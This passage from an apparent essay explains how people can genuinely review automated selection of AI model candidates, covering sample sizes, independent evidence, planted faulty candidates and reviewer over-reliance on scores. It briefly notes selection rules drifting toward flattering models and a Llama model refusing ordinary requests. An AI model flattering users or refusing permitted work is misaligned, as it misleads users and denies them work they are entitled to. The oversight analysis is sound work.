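The same calculation applies to a model if each answer counts as an item. There are some important differences, however:

- A factory samples the goods it will ship. A developer samples answers to test prompts, and users may ask for other things.
- A gauge gives nearly the same reading whoever holds it, while raters often disagree about whether an answer is acceptable.
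- A factory doesn't normally make 1,000 batches and submit the one that did best on inspection. The 80 answers must therefore come from prompts that played no part in the selection.

The inability to judge discarded candidates matters less than it first appears, because people can directly test the released model, which is the one that can harm users. Wrongly discarding a good candidate leaves the developer with a somewhat worse model. The discards matter more over many rounds. If the selection rule slightly favours flattering candidates each time, the models may gradually become more flattering even though every winner passes inspection. Reviewers would notice this only by examining the rule, sampling the discards or comparing the winner with a much older model.

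People can't meaningfully review thousands of individual selections, but they can review the process that makes them and the candidate it produces. Whether they do so in practice depends on conditions that a developer can test.

### Conditions for a real review

People should approve the selection rule before anyone sees the scores. An auditor can check this by comparing the dated rule with the final decision and counting the exceptions. Outsiders can make this check for Agaram, whose developers published their rule and its exceptions, but not for Cursor's five-hour cycle.

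The reviewers also need evidence that didn't come from the evaluators that made the selection. The developer can test whether they have such evidence by secretly including a candidate with a serious fault that those evaluators miss. Meta's Llama model that refused ordinary requests would work well, because anyone who reads its answers can see the fault. If the reviewers approve it, they are relying on the evaluators' scores.

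Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, whereas adding explanations can increase it unless they make the output easy to check. A developer could measure over-reliance by attaching wrong recommendations to a few practice cases and counting how often reviewers abandon a correct first judgment, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from a report of the test results, so its members normally see the scores before forming their own judgment.

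The sample has to be large enough to detect the failure that worries the reviewers. They can calculate how high the failure rate could be given the sample, and the review should report the result. If they find no failures in 300 answers, for example, the review should state that the failure rate could be as high as 1%, because "no failures" sounds reassuring without showing the person signing off what risk they are accepting. If a failure could be fatal, a random sample of any practical size will be too small, and the reviewers will also need targeted attacks and safeguards that work when the model fails.

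Rejecting a selection has to be easy enough that people do it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type one correct number to do so. Naming and proving a fault in a language model is much more work, and GPT-4o's testers had only a feeling that something was off. A reviewer should at least be able to delay a release while someone investigates.

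The record of past refusals is a useful test of whether people can review these selections, but a perfect approval record is ambiguous. If a reviewer approves 50 candidates in a row, the review may have been careless, or all 50 may have been good. If one candidate in ten deserved refusal, a careful reviewer would approve all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Checking whether the reviewer refuses the secretly included faulty candidate can distinguish the two cases. OpenAI has refused at least one candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor test results.

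Finally, when reviewers refuse the selected candidate, the developer should change the process as well as the winner. The same rule ranked the runner-up, which often comes from the same training run, so it may have the same fault. Reviewers can test the next few candidates for that fault. If those fail too, the developer needs to change the training or the rule, as the Agaram team did after its model got worse at translation.
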